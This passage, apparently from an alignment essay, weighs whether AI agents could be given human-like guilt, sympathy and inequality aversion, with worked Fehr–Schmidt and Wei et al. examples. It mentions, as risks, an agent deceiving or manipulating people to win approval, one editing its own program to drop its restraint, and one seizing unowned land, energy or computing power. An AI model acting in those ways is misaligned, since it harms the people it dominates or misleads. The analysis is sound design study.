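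An artificial agent that needs no partners gains nothing from a good reputation, but it could still have human-like restraint. A motive can outlast its purpose, and designers can give an agent a motive that has never been useful to it. But the kind of motive matters. A powerful agent that wants real people's approval can get it by deceiving or manipulating them. If the agent instead wants to live up to an imagined judge, the restraint lasts only as long as the judge stays the same.

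One reader of Byrnes's December 2025 post described imagining the approval of a fictional character they chose, in place of the people whose approval they used to imagine. They had been very selfless, but afterwards felt proud of doing things that benefited themselves. This is a single anecdote, but an agent that could edit its own program might find such a change much easier. In reply to similar worries, Byrnes argues that an agent that values honesty would avoid the change because it would see that the change would make it less honest. That is plausible for an agent that already cares strongly about the value, but less so for one that experiences its guilt as a nuisance.

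Removing the concern for reputation could also weaken sympathy. Byrnes thinks people pay attention to suffering partly because they like to imagine that others would admire their compassion. If a designer kept only sympathy because it seemed the purer motive, the agent might avoid paying attention to suffering.

### How strong to make it

The best reply to many of these objections is that a designer doesn't have to copy people. The average person's β is too low to stop them from taking from others, but a programmer can set it to any value. Byrnes argues similarly that since extremely strong sympathy would override everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, some strength in between should be useful, though he doesn't know which.

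In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the useful settings of β for an agent that is ahead of everyone else in a group of n lie between (n − 1)/n and 1. Below that range, the agent will take a unit from someone else for itself. Above it, the agent will refuse gains that harm nobody, and will even destroy its own property to reduce its lead. With a β of 1.2, for example, an agent that has 10 units while one other person has 4 values this outcome at 10 − 7.2 = 2.8, so it would rather throw away 6 units and have 4. The useful range is only 1/n wide. It runs from 0.5 to 1 for two people, but it is one millionth wide for a group of a million, where almost any error in setting β would make the agent willing either to take from others or to destroy what it has.

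Designers would do better to change the formula. They could have the agent compare itself only with the person it would be taking from, which keeps the threshold at 1/2. They could also use the formula of Wei and colleagues, which never rewards waste. With equal weights and a ρ of −1, it gives a value of 1.8 when the agent has nine units and a person has one, 4 when they have four each, and 1 when they have one each. The agent would accept a loss of two units from their combined total to make things equal, but would not throw away eight of its own units to match the person.

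But if a formula never rewards waste, an agent following it always benefits from a gain that leaves nobody else worse off, so it will accept every such gain, however far ahead it already is. It could then dominate people by claiming land, energy or computing power that nobody owned yet. An agent that refuses such gains must sometimes leave useful things unused. Designers can reduce this waste by letting the agent give what it declines to someone else, which the children with the red handle could not do.

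A strong aversion would also make the agent less useful to its owners and easier for others to exploit. In Mehta and Shah's experiment, the two agents' combined return fell from 22.7 with no guilt to 18.4 with the guilt weight taken from human data. Competing companies may be unwilling to accept such losses, and those that do may find their agents outcompeted by agents with a weaker aversion.
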